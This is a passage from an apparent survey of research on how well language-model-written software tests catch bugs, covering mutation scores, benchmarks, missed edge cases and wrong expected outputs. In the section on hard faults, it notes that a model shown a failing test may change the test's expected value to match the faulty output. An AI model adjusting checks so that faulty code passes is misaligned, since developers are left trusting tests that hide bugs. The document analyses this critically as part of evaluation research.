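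This left an average of 74 mutants per application. Of these, 73% fail exactly one reference test, compared with 32.4% before the narrowing. Besides the test it was meant to fail, a mutant fails an average of 0.17% of the others, or about one more test in a suite of 679.

Choosing such narrow faults lowers the score. Suppose an agent's suite has a 50% chance of containing an equivalent of any given reference test. If only one reference test catches a mutant, the agent's suite has a 50% chance of catching it. If five reference tests catch it and the chances are independent, that rises to 1 - 0.5^5, or about 97%. A mutation score of 50% on TestSuiteBench is therefore closer to the share of individual requirements that a suite checks than to the share of ordinary bugs it would catch.

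Narrow faults still matter because developers quickly notice a bug that breaks dozens of tests, so the bugs that reach users are more likely to be ones that few tests expose. But a fault can be too narrow to be realistic. Egashira and colleagues give an example from hostctl, one of the applications. An agent without special instructions made a mutant that failed only when the user added three domains with exactly the names in the reference test, which nobody else would think to test. When the researchers told the agent to change the underlying logic, it made a mutant that kept only the first of the three domains, whatever their names. They used this instruction throughout and removed mutants that still depended on specific inputs.

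### Scores on TestSuiteBench

Egashira and colleagues tested six models, the newest released in September 2026. They also asked each model to build the applications from the same specifications.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by the model's own application | Cost of one test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
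| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the two percentages measure different things. An application that passes 92% of 679 tests fails about 54 of them, so the models' own applications contained many faults too. Most mutants fail only one test, and the average mutant would score more than 99% if scored the same way.

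Test suites that were too small are a more likely main cause of the low mutation scores than misunderstanding of the specification. Sol's score stayed at about 38% even when it could run the working application and see the right answers. Its suites were about a fifth of the size of the reference suites, while Opus's were only about 9% smaller than the reference suites. Many of Sol's tests checked a feature in its simplest form and left out combinations of inputs.

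Sol scored 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at a very high one, which cost about five times as much. Opus often built its own version of the application to try its tests on, apparently in 149 of the 165 cases, and in 33 cases it seems to have planted faults of its own. Sol built its own version in four cases and never planted faults. This difference may help explain their scores, but DeepSeek V4 Flash built its own version far more often than Sol and still scored lower.

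Combining suites from different models helped less. Opus's suites killed 54% of all 12,130 mutants, and adding those from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, their combined suites would have killed about 82%, so the models evidently tend to leave out the same tests.

The specifications were much more detailed than most developers' documentation. When Egashira and colleagues replaced them with the official documentation for 30 extensively documented applications, Sol wrote 40% fewer tests, and its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Some of the mutants may break requirements that aren't in the official documentation, in which case no tester could have known to check for them.

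Egashira and colleagues didn't ask experienced developers to write tests from the same specifications, so we don't know whether a person would score above or below 55.5%. The reference suites can't serve as the human comparison, because they kill every mutant only as a result of how the mutants were chosen.

### Faults planted in single files and methods

Earlier benchmarks gave models smaller jobs and let them see the code. For *TestGenEval* (2024), Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière collected 1,210 pairs of code and test files from 11 popular Python projects and asked models to write a test file for each code file. The best model, GPT-4o, covered an average of 35.2% of the lines and had a mutation score of 18.8%. The developers' own test files had a median coverage of 60.4%, which is only roughly comparable with GPT-4o's average.

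Many of GPT-4o's tests were wrong. No test passed in 36% of its test files, and every test passed in only 7.5%. Models also added little to tests that people had already written. When a model was given a developer's test file without the last test and asked to write one, it raised coverage by at most half a percentage point.

Researchers built tools around the models to make up for such weaknesses. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) ran four of these tools with newer models than the tools were designed for. HITS has the model divide a method into pieces and test each piece, and SymPrompt asks for a test of every path through the code. CoverUp asks for more tests of lines that earlier ones missed, while TestSpark adds related code to the prompt. The study also included plain prompting, which only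 asks for tests that cover the whole method, then shows the model any errors and lets it try again up to five times.

They ran all five methods on every class in six Java projects, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. A standard program called PIT planted the faults by making small changes to the code.

| Method | Line coverage | Mutation score | Average number of requests to the model |
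|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 50.0% | 33.8% | 11,815 |
| SymPrompt | 41.0% | 28.4% | 5,602 |
| HITS | 42.4% | 28.0% | 16,735 |
| CoverUp | 38.9% | 26.3% | 12,741 |
| TestSpark | 23.7% | 13.9% | 7,023 |

Plain prompting did best overall, although SymPrompt came fairly close with fewer than half as many requests. This suggests that techniques designed to compensate for weak models can lose their value as models improve. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Nearly 20% of the generated tests did not compile, and almost 43% failed on the existing code. Konstantinou and colleagues discarded both groups before measuring the scores, but discarding the failing tests makes sense only if the existing code is correct.

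### Harder and easier mutants

How researchers plant faults can matter more than which model writes the tests. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 800 bugs that developers had reported and fixed, 500 in Python and the rest in nine other languages. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 planted new faults in the files the developers had changed. Each resulting faulty version, or mutant, had to fail at least one of the tests that the developers' fix had made pass.

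SWE-Mutation then had a model write ten test suites for each bug, and kept a mutant only if more than three of the suites missed it and it ranked in the harder half. TestSuiteBench also selects for difficulty, but it favors faults that few reference tests catch. Both methods lower the scores.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also made mutants with fixed rules, as PIT does, and with a model that was given a few examples but could not explore the project. For four of the seven models, the table shows the share of each kind of mutant killed by the Python tests they wrote from scratch.

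| Model | Mutants made by rules | Mutants made by a model from examples | Mutants made by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 69.5% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.2% | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.6% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| Average of all seven models | 71.0% | 55.0% | 39.8% |

Sonnet 4.5 led Qwen3-Coder by only 3 points on the mutants made by rules, but by 30 points on those made by an agent. Easy mutants can therefore hide large differences between models. The agent that made the hard mutants was based on a Claude model, which might have biased the scores towards other Claude models. Sun and colleagues checked this by having DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder make the mutants instead, and the scores changed by no more than 1.5 points.

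These figures come from a simple agent that could only run shell commands. With Claude Code, which has special tools for editing files, Sonnet 4.5 killed 71.7% of the mutants made by an agent. The formula for this score doesn't require the tests to pass on the corrected code, so invalid tests may account for some of the kills.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to improve the project's existing tests, which had missed the reported bug. Using Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 produced a suite that killed 81.2% of the mutants that the existing tests had missed. The developers had written those tests before anyone reported the bug, so this result doesn't make the model a better tester than they are. The tests the developers wrote for the fix kill every mutant, but again only because of how Sun and colleagues chose the mutants.

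### How well planted faults predict real ones

Planted faults are useful only if tests that catch them also tend to catch real ones. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined this with 318 Java methods for which they had both a version with a real bug and the developers' correction. Eleven models, two of them in two modes, wrote more than 100,000 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

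When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, those with higher mutation scores also detected more of the real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Branch coverage had the same correlation with bug detection. With only 13 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.

Mutation score was only weakly related to the detection of real bugs for suites from the same model. Zhao and colleagues drew many random groups of 100 methods and found that a group with a higher mutation score was only slightly more likely to have detected more bugs. One reason may be that random groups from the same model differ much less than suites from different models, which makes any relationship harder to see.

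These tests would be useful for regression testing, which protects correct code against future mistakes. A mutation score cannot measure how well they find bugs that are already there, because mutation testing starts with tests that pass on the existing code. A correct test of the faulty largest-sum function on [-5, -2] fails, so the tester has to remove it before counting any mutants, and it contributes nothing to the score even though it finds the real bug.

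Coverage can still be measured on faulty code, but when Zhao and colleagues gave the models the faulty versions, it correlated only weakly with detecting the bugs, even across models.

A higher mutation score is therefore reasonable evidence that one model writes better regression tests than another. It doesn't give the share of real bugs the tests will catch, because the score also depends on how hard the planted faults are to detect. For the same reason, Opus's 55.5% on TestSuiteBench and Sonnet 4.5's 71.7% on SWE-Mutation don't show that Sonnet 4.5 writes better tests.

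### Bugs that developers made

Agents do worse when they have to find real bugs without hints. *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, November 2026) tested seven agents on 100 tasks from 78 Python projects, each with several recorded defects. The agents had to turn requirements into tests without a bug report or a list of files to inspect. They scored 91.5% on the validity of their tests and 80.5% on coverage of the relevant code, but only 26.4% on exposing the defects. TestSuiteBench showed the same gap between valid tests and useful ones, but it used mutants that researchers had designed to be narrow.

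The agents also had to locate the defects. They identified 78.1% of the faulty files but only 51.3% of the faulty functions. Writing their own tests, rather than relying on those already in the projects, raised the share of faulty functions they found by just 2.8 percentage points.

Models find it easier to write tests when they have a description of the bug, but they still often fail. In SWE-Mutation, the models also had to write tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix. A single invalid test in a suite made the whole attempt fail. Using Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded for 40.4% of the 500 Python bugs when writing tests from scratch, and for 59.2% when improving existing tests.

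*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used 29 real bugs from Python projects to compare tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with tests written by people. The model wrote one test function for each bug. A test detected the bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one.

| | Tests by the model | Tests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs detected, out of 29 | 20 (69.0%) | 5 (17.2%) |
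| Line coverage | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Branch coverage | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Average length in lines | 31.0 | 9.6 |

The model did much better than people in the first row, but the two sides had very different information. The model's prompt could include a description of the bug and the exact changes that fixed it. The people had written general tests before the bug or independently of it. Those tests were likely to do badly, since bugs often end up in such a collection because existing tests missed them.

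Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and say that the model's advantage would disappear without it. Their study supports the narrower conclusion that a model can often write a useful regression test once a developer has found and fixed a bug. Even then, the model failed on nine of the 29 bugs. For eight other functions, a researcher wrote tests with the same information as the model, but Vathana and colleagues measured bug detection only on the 29 bugs. The study therefore does not provide a fair comparison between people and the model.

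The coverage figures are averages over all 52 tasks in the study, not just the 29 bugs. The differences in coverage are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in bug detection is too large for that. This agrees with Zhang's result that tests can have high coverage and still be poor at detecting bugs.

### Faults in code written by models

Models now write much of the code that needs testing, and their mistakes may differ from those of developers. To collect such mistakes, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write 233,300 short Python programs for *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Half of the task descriptions were deliberately poor, for example ambiguous or incomplete. In 73,785 cases, the program behaved differently from the reference solution.

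Hamidi and colleagues discarded any fault that at least a quarter of the available tests exposed. They then kept the hardest remaining fault for each model on each task, which left 6,066 faults. A model wrote tests for each faulty program. From these tests, they repeatedly drew small suites that matched the full set's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

They counted separately how often the suites triggered a fault and how often they detected it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. It detects the fault only if the expected output also shows that the program is wrong. A test of the faulty largest-sum function with the input [-5, -2] and the expected output 0 triggers the fault but doesn't detect it.

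| How the suites were chosen | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| To match the full line coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| To match the full branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| To match the full mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The suites triggered about a third of these hard faults but detected almost none. This may be partly because the tests were written with the plain prompting that Konstantinou and colleagues had used. This method shows the model the faulty code, runs the new tests and reports any errors for the model to fix. If a test rightly expects -2 and the faulty program returns 0, the model may change the test to expect 0.

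Hamidi and colleagues tried to fix this by hiding the code. They kept the inputs that had triggered a fault and asked a model to work out the expected outputs from the task description alone. For the suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. The best result was 28.6%, for faults that GPT-5-mini had made on one of the four sets of tasks.

These percentages appear to be shares of all faults, including those no test triggered. In the best case, the original suites had triggered 77.4% of the faults, so the new expected outputs caught about 37% of the faults they could have caught. Detection did not change for the suites chosen by coverage, which is puzzling because better expected outputs should help any suite that triggers a fault. Hamidi and colleagues point out that the inputs stayed the same. That would explain why the suites triggered no more faults, but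 detection could still have improved for the faults they already triggered.

The detection rates are also much lower than one would expect for ordinary model mistakes, because Hamidi and colleagues had already removed 59% of the faulty programs as too easy to detect. About 16% of all the faulty programs failed more than 99% of the available tests. Some of the remaining "faults" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description, which a tester could not recognise as wrong without knowing what the user meant.

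## The cases that generated tests leave out

A mutation score shows how many faults a suite misses, but not which tests would have caught them. Several groups of researchers have therefore examined generated tests to see which inputs, paths and checks are missing. Their evidence ranges from counts over thousands of test files to single examples.

### Listing what a thorough test would do

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the Shi group that built CodeHacker) collected 14,320 test files for 895 complicated Java functions. Four models each wrote one file per function under each of four prompting methods.

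The BlindSpotEval framework goes through the code of a function, such as one that calculates the price of some tickets, and lists what a thorough test would do.

```
int price(String quantity, String coupon) {
    int n = 0;
    int each = 0;
    try {
        n = Integer.parseInt(quantity);
    } catch (NumberFormatException e) {
        n = 1;
    }
    switch (coupon) {
        case "HALF": each = 5;  break;
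        case "FREE": each = 0;  break;
        default:     each = 10;
    }
    return n * each;
}
```

If the quantity isn't a number, Java throws an exception to signal the error, and the catch block handles it by charging for one ticket. The default branch handles every coupon except "HALF" and "FREE". A model might test the function with ("4", "HALF"), which should give 20, and ("4", "FREE"), which should give 0. Neither test reaches the catch block or the default branch.

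BlindSpotEval scores test inputs by boundary-value adequacy, the share of certain awkward values that the tests supply. Most of these values depend on each parameter's type. The tests should try null (Java's marker for a missing value) and the empty string for text, zero and a negative value for a number, and both true and false for a boolean. If the code compares a number with 5, the tests should also try 5 and a value on each side of it. For the ticket function, they should try null and the empty string for both the quantity and the coupon.

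Control-flow adequacy measures whether the tests detect changes to the paths through the code. For example, BlindSpotEval might empty the default branch, so that the input ("4", "NONE") returns 0 instead of 40, and rerun the tests. It gives credit only if a check on the result fails, not if the code accidentally crashes. For an "if" statement, it makes the condition always true and then always false, and gives half a point for each change the tests detect.

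The remaining measure, oracle strength, is whether the tests' checks catch wrong return values. BlindSpotEval changes what the function returns, for example a price of 20 to 21. A test that requires exactly 20 detects the change, while a test that only requires a positive price does not. This measure covers only the code that the tests reached.

Only 72.1% of the test files could be scored, because the rest failed or contained no real test. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote most of the unusable files, so it contributed about 12% of the scored files.

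### Unusual inputs and error handling

The tests supplied true and false in over 93% of the cases where a function took a boolean, but they supplied null in only 34.8% of the cases where it applied, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. Null, empty and negative values made up about three quarters of all the values on BlindSpotEval's lists.

A test suite can reach full branch coverage without ever testing a null value. Shi and colleagues give the example of a condition that is true if a piece of text is either null or empty. One test with empty text and one with "a" produce both outcomes of the condition, which is all that branch coverage requires.

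When BlindSpotEval emptied exception handlers, the generated tests detected the change for one handler in ten, a control-flow score of 0.100. Default branches scored 0.312 and ordinary "if" statements scored 0.448. A standard mutation score would show little of this, because PIT, the usual tool for planting faults in Java code, could plant them in only 45.3% of the handlers and 1.4% of the statements that throw exceptions.

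Some of these omissions may be harmless. BlindSpotEval requires a test with null wherever the type allows it, even if the programmer never meant the function to accept null. The empty list is not a legal input to the largest-sum function, for example, but tests for a Java version would lose credit for leaving it out. Tests also cannot detect some changes to the code. Removing "each = 0" from the "FREE" case of the ticket function has no effect, because the variable is already 0. Emptying a handler that only writes a message to a log may have no effect that an ordinary test can detect.

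The input measure can also miss values that the tests do supply. It is calculated from the test code without running it, and the values of 29.3% of the arguments passed to the functions could not be determined. An empty list, for example, may not count if the test gets it from a complicated helper method. This probably matters more for lists than for booleans, which programmers usually write out as "true" or "false". The measure also counts a null input even if the test then checks nothing.

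A parameter's type can also be a poor guide to what needs testing. A quantity of "-2" with the coupon "HALF" gives a price of -10, which is probably a fault. BlindSpotEval would not require this test because the quantity is text.

### Why models prefer ordinary cases

Shi and colleagues suggest that models tend to test what the source code states explicitly. A boolean has only two values to try, and a comparison with "HALF" gives the model a string to test. Nothing in the ticket function mentions null, so the model has to add that case without a cue from the code.

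This explanation fits the results for booleans but not all the others. When the code compared a number with a fixed bound, GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt always tried a value above the bound but tried the bound itself only half the time. The bound appears in the code, so a tendency to choose typical values must also contribute.

The table shows GPT-5.4's results with each prompting method. In the second method, the model plans its tests before writing them. In the third, it also sees which of PIT's mutants survived and revises the tests once. Panta is an existing tool that looks for paths the tests have missed and has the model repair its tests. The first four rows give the percentage of expected values supplied, and the last two give control-flow scores out of 100.

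| What the tests should cover | Plain prompt | Planning | Planning and feedback | Panta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 33 | 66 | 69 | 26 |
| Empty value | 49 | 40 | 55 | 32 |
| Zero | 56 | 76 | 81 | 50 |
| Number exactly at a bound | 50 | 95 | 100 | 42 |
| Default branch | 36 | 34 | 35 | 43 |
| "If" statement | 72 | 63 | 67 | 69 |

Planning doubled the use of null, which suggests that the model could already write tests that use null but often left them out. Gemini 3.6 Flash improved by a similar amount, from 31% to 62%, while Gemma 4 31B rose only from 22% to 33%. Planning did not improve GPT-5.4's tests of default branches, and the model's tests of exception handlers scored no more than 18 with planning, feedback or Panta. Passing null takes one word, but reaching a handler may require the test to make a file or network connection fail. The comparison is approximate because each method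 produced usable tests for a somewhat different set of functions.

The gaps remained in simpler code. When GPT-5.4 and Gemma wrote tests for 700 simpler functions, with a median length of three lines, negative and empty values were again among the least covered. Coverage was better for null values, but they applied to only 74 parameters. The simpler functions had no exception handlers, so the experiment can't show whether handlers are easier to test in simple code.

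### Combinations of inputs

A test suite can try every option of a program and still miss a fault that appears only when a user combines options. On TestSuiteBench, the best agent's tests detected 55.5% of the mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberately added fault. Egashira and colleagues inspected several mutants that tests had missed. In one, a code-search tool ignores the second file it is given. Claude Opus 5 caught this fault because one of its tests named two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because its test named only one.

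Another mutant of the same tool survived both suites. It ignores JavaScript expressions that use the keyword "await", but only if the user doesn't name a file and the tool searches the current folder. Opus had tested "await" in Python and a different pattern in JavaScript, and had named a file both times, so neither test met all the conditions that trigger the fault.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a search tool supports 5 languages, 20 patterns and 3 ways of choosing files. Twenty tests are enough to try each option at least once, but there are 300 combinations. Pairing every language with every pattern takes at least 100 tests. If a fault appears only with one particular combination of all three, 20 different combinations chosen at random have about a 7% chance of including it.

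Testing a similar option can also give false reassurance. Cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters, has one option that makes all the characters bold and another that makes only some bold. One mutant crashes whenever the user chooses all bold. Opus caught the fault by testing that option, but Sol missed it because its closest test used the other one.

Test suites for longer specifications, which have more requirements to combine, tended to have lower mutation scores. The correlation between mutation score and number of sections was -0.42 for Sol but only -0.16 for Opus, whose suites were much larger.

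### States that no test checks

Programs that store information as they run need tests of what happens at each stage. In *From What to How*, He, Chen and Cao (2026) gave seven models the requirements and code of 30 small Java projects and asked them to write acceptance tests, which check whether finished software does what its users asked for.

One project was an airline booking system in which a reservation can be pending, confirmed or cancelled. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, wrote tests that made a booking, confirmed it and then cancelled it. They checked the confirmed and cancelled states but never the pending one, so a program that gave new bookings the wrong status could pass as long as the later steps worked. The model also wrote a second test that did the same thing and covered nothing new.

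The three states and two actions, confirming and cancelling, give six combinations. The model's test covered two of them, confirming a pending booking and cancelling a confirmed one. It did not, for example, try to confirm a cancelled booking, which the program should perhaps refuse. But He and colleagues (not the group that built HardTests) give only this example of a missing state, which isn't enough to show how common the problem is.

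### Checks that accept wrong results

Even a test with the right input can miss a fault if it checks too little. The earlier test that accepted a Zsh script in place of an Elvish one came from Opus's suite. Sol's suite tested the feature's help text but never checked an Elvish script.

BlindSpotEval's results suggest that such weak checks are more common for complicated return values than for simple ones. The tests detected 89.9% of changes to booleans and 71.0% of changes to collections, such as lists. They did worst on objects that group several values together, detecting only 53 of 163 changes (32.5%) when BlindSpotEval made a function return an object of the right type but with default values inside. A test may check that a customer record exists, for example, without checking the name or address in it.

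Tests of exceptions were also often too broad. They detected 62.5% of the cases in which BlindSpotEval replaced one type of exception with another. A test that accepts any exception will pass even when the ticket function fails for a different reason than the one it was meant to check.

These figures cover only code that the tests reached, so they are higher than the share of all return values and exceptions that the tests would check properly. An exception that no test triggers lowers the control-flow score but does not affect oracle strength.

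### Large and tightly constrained inputs

Some inputs are missing because the model's attempts to generate them failed. In TC-Bench, Luo and colleagues found that many attempts to generate very large inputs, such as huge graphs, ran out of memory or time. The attempts correctly called for a large test but did not allow for the computer's limits.

Other problems accept only inputs with a special structure. One requires a particular kind of connected graph with a route from the first node to the last. None of the five methods produced a legal input for it, so the problem ended up with no tests. A validator would not have fixed this, because it only rejects illegal inputs.

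A suite can also contain large inputs but leave one important dimension small. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 40 tests for the earlier sliding-window problem. The tests caught six of the eight wrong programs but missed the other two, which set aside too little space. Luo and colleagues think catching those two requires a very wide window and an array of nearly a million steadily rising or falling numbers, whereas the model's large arrays were random.

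The code of the two programs suggests that a test needs only a wide window to expose their faults. Both programs prepare a table of the smallest or largest number in every stretch whose length is a power of two, then combine two overlapping stretches to cover the window. One table stops at stretches of 131,072 numbers, so the program reads outside it once the window reaches 262,144. The other stops at 262,144, so its program does the same once the window reaches 524,288. Beyond those widths, the programs would give wrong answers on almost any array, including a random one. If the model had used arrays of a million numbers and drawn the window's width evenly from 1 to a million, nearly half of its tests would have had windows wide enough to expose both faults.

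### Inputs that make programs slow

Tests that expose slow programs are also scarce, as the experiment by Yang and colleagues showed. Sometimes a test misses the problem only because its input is too small. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The function calls itself twice for every number above 1, so it makes about 30 million calls for the 35th number and about 10^21 for the 100th. At ten million calls a second, the 35th takes three seconds and the 100th more than three million years. One of the test suites compared in the paper stopped at 35 and missed the problem, while another went up to 100 and found it.

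Other slow programs fail only on an input with a particular shape, such as the long chain in the earlier tree problem, so making the numbers larger is not enough to expose them.

Researchers can also lose these tests after a model has written them. Luo and colleagues count a test only if eight correct programs pass it. They found that slow but correct programs timed out on many difficult legal inputs, which would have removed those tests, so they chose the eight programs from submissions with running times in the lowest fifth of the range. Generated tests then caused crashes or timeouts in at least 350 programs whose only failures on the official tests were wrong answers. Models can therefore produce such inputs, though less often than inputs that expose wrong answers.

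### Tests based on general properties

Most of the tests described so far pair one input with one expected output. In property-based testing, the tester instead writes a rule that should hold for every legal input, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The rule is the oracle, so nobody has to work out the expected output for each input.

The quality of the rule matters as much as the inputs. A tester might require the largest-sum function to return at least the largest single number in the list. Both the correct program and the faulty version satisfy this rule, because the faulty version returns 0 when all the numbers are negative. A stronger rule would require the result to equal the best sum found by trying every run. The faulty version fails that test on [-1], which a generator of short lists would soon produce.

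Tanaka and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write both kinds of test for 16 short Python problems from HumanEval, a widely used benchmark. They chose problems whose standard solutions had faults involving edge cases, such as boundary values, unusual structures or slow running times. Each kind found 11 of the 16 faults, and together they found 13. The table lists five of the problems where at least one kind missed the fault.

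| What the function does | Fault | Property-based tests | Example tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates Fibonacci numbers | too slow for large inputs | found it with inputs up to 100 | missed it with inputs up to 35 |
| Checks whether dictionary keys all have the same case | ignores keys after the second | found it with varied dictionaries | missed it |
| Replaces spaces with underscores | turns two spaces at the end into one underscore | missed it | found it with a test of two spaces |
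| Returns one value if *n* is prime and another if not | treats zero and negative numbers as prime | missed it because every *n* was at least 1 | found it with 0, -1 and -7 |
| Calculates the remainder when 2^*n* is divided by *p* | wrong when *n* is 0 and *p* is 1 | missed it | missed it |

In two other functions, both kinds of test also missed faults that appear only with very large integers. The property-based tests went no higher than 1,000 and the example tests no higher than 1,024.

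Property-based tests still require thinking of unusual cases, because the model chooses which inputs the generator can produce. In the prime-number problem, the model excluded zero and negative numbers, so the test never tried them. The Fibonacci test had a very weak rule, requiring only that the result not be negative, but it worked anyway because the function took too long to return anything.

The improvement from 11 to 13 is hard to interpret with so few problems. If the two kinds of tests missed faults independently, together they should find about 14. Tanaka and colleagues did not check whether two separately written sets of example tests would have done as well as one set of each kind. They also removed invalid tests by hand before counting, which would be harder for a developer without a known correct answer.

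### Whether people leave out the same cases

Shi and colleagues did not run their measures on tests written by people, so their figures can't show whether people leave out nulls or negative numbers more often than models do. Citing earlier research, they argue that developers also prefer ordinary inputs and that these gaps are not specific to models.

HumanEval provides some evidence that people miss such cases. It averages 7.7 tests per problem, and 21 of its 164 standard solutions failed when Tanaka and colleagues ran them on a much larger set of tests. They left out five because the problem descriptions were ambiguous. The other 16 had the edge-case faults used in their study, which the benchmark's builders had evidently overlooked.

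He and colleagues compared their own tests with those of seven models more directly. Their tests ran an average of 80% of the lines in the 30 projects, and so did the tests by DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models. After inspecting the 70-billion-parameter model's tests, they concluded that people write more concise and varied tests. But they had deliberately planned their own tests to include boundary values, so they may have been more careful than most developers. They did not measure how many faults either set of tests would find.

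People and models therefore seem likely to share some testing habits, but nobody has measured how similar the gaps in their tests are. If the gaps are very similar, generated tests deserve less trust in the common situation where a developer has overlooked a case. For example, if a developer forgets to handle null in a function, a model with the same habit will write a test that omits null and passes despite the bug.

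### Remedies that researchers have tried

Few experiments have tried to fix one kind of omission at a time. Several results below are changes in an overall score, so they may have come from catching other faults.

| What is missing | Evidence | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|
| Null, empty and negative inputs | supplied in 34.8%, 38.8% and 23.8% of cases (Shi and colleagues) | planning and feedback raised GPT-5.4's use of null from 33% to 69% |
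| Exception handlers and default branches | scores of 0.100 and 0.312 (Shi and colleagues) | planning and feedback left GPT-5.4's score for default branches almost unchanged |
| Combinations of inputs | "await" in JavaScript with no file named (Egashira and colleagues) | more reasoning raised Sol's overall mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5% |
| States of a program | pending bookings never checked (He and colleagues) | a list of test cases written by people made more tests valid but did not raise line coverage |
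| Precise checks | 32.5% of changes to the values inside objects detected (Shi and colleagues) | access to the working application barely changed Sol's overall mutation score (Egashira and colleagues) |
| Large or tightly constrained inputs | one problem with no legal tests at all (Luo and colleagues) | none of five methods, including one with a validator, produced a legal input for that problem |
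| Inputs that make programs slow | Fibonacci tests that stopped at 35 (Tanaka and colleagues) | property-based tests with inputs up to 100 found the fault |

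## Wrong expected outputs and errors shared with the code under test

A test of the faulty largest-sum function on [-5, -2] works only if its expected output is -2, so whoever writes it needs a reliable source for the answer. The table lists five common sources and what each would do with this input.

| Source of the expected output | How it gives an answer for [-5, -2] | When the answer is wrong |
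|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | the model works out the answer from the problem statement | the model misreads the statement or miscalculates |
| The code under test | a tool runs the program and records its output, here 0 | the program is wrong on that input |
| A vote of generated solutions | a tool runs several programs and takes the most common output | the most common output comes from a shared mistake |
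| A slow brute-force program | the program compares the sums of all three runs, -5, -2 and -7 | its author misread the statement |
| Independent human solutions | a tool runs programs that a contest judge has accepted | most of them share a mistake that the judge's tests missed |

### Answers from a model

Shi and colleagues, who built BlindSpotEval, found that 623 of their 14,320 generated test files (4.4%) failed because an assertion (a check on a program's result) had the wrong expected value. Among the files that compiled and contained a real test, the share was about 5%. They counted a value as wrong if it didn't match what the existing code did, which they assumed to be correct. The models could see that code, so they could often work out what the function would return.

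Models made more mistakes when they had to complete an existing test. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) removed the assertions from automatically generated tests for 24 Java projects and asked four models to write new ones. Between 49% and 77% of the new assertions passed on the correct code, depending on the model and how much code it was given. GPT-4o-mini did best when given the whole class, but about 6% of its assertions still did not compile, and another 17% compiled but failed.

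When the researchers asked for five assertions per test, at least one passed in 84% to 97% of cases. This helps only someone who can tell which of the five is right. A tool that picks whichever assertion passes on the current code still uses that code as its oracle.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer agents do better when given a detailed specification. But even at the 96.1% validity rate that Claude Opus 5 reached in TestSuiteBench, about 23 tests in a suite of 600 would be wrong, and a correct program would fail those tests.

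Asking a model for a brute-force program instead of an answer avoids arithmetic errors, but the model can still misread the problem. Incorrect brute-force programs caused most of the false counterexamples in the study by Sinha and colleagues. Brute force is also impractical for large inputs, since a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion contiguous runs to compare.

### How tests come to approve faulty code

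A test that reveals a fault has to fail on the faulty code. Many test-writing tools keep only the tests that pass on the existing code, so they discard any that reveal a fault in it. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) criticised this practice in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. They ran such tools on code with real bugs and found that the tools could reject tests that exposed a bug and keep tests that treated the buggy behaviour as correct.

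Removing this filter would not solve the whole problem, because a model that reads faulty code may take the faulty behaviour as intended. In another experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues showed models some code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. They paired the same correct assertions with the correct code and with a faulty mutant of it. The models judged these assertions correct less often when the code was faulty. The table shows the results when the models saw the whole class.

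| Model | Correct assertions accepted with correct code | Correct assertions accepted with faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

GPT-5-mini, which Konstantinou and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, was the most accurate model with correct code but also lost the most accuracy, 27 points, when the code was faulty. The older models' low scores on correct code are harder to interpret, because a model sometimes rejected a correct assertion for being too vague to be useful. That doesn't explain the drop from correct to faulty code, since the assertions were the same in both cases.

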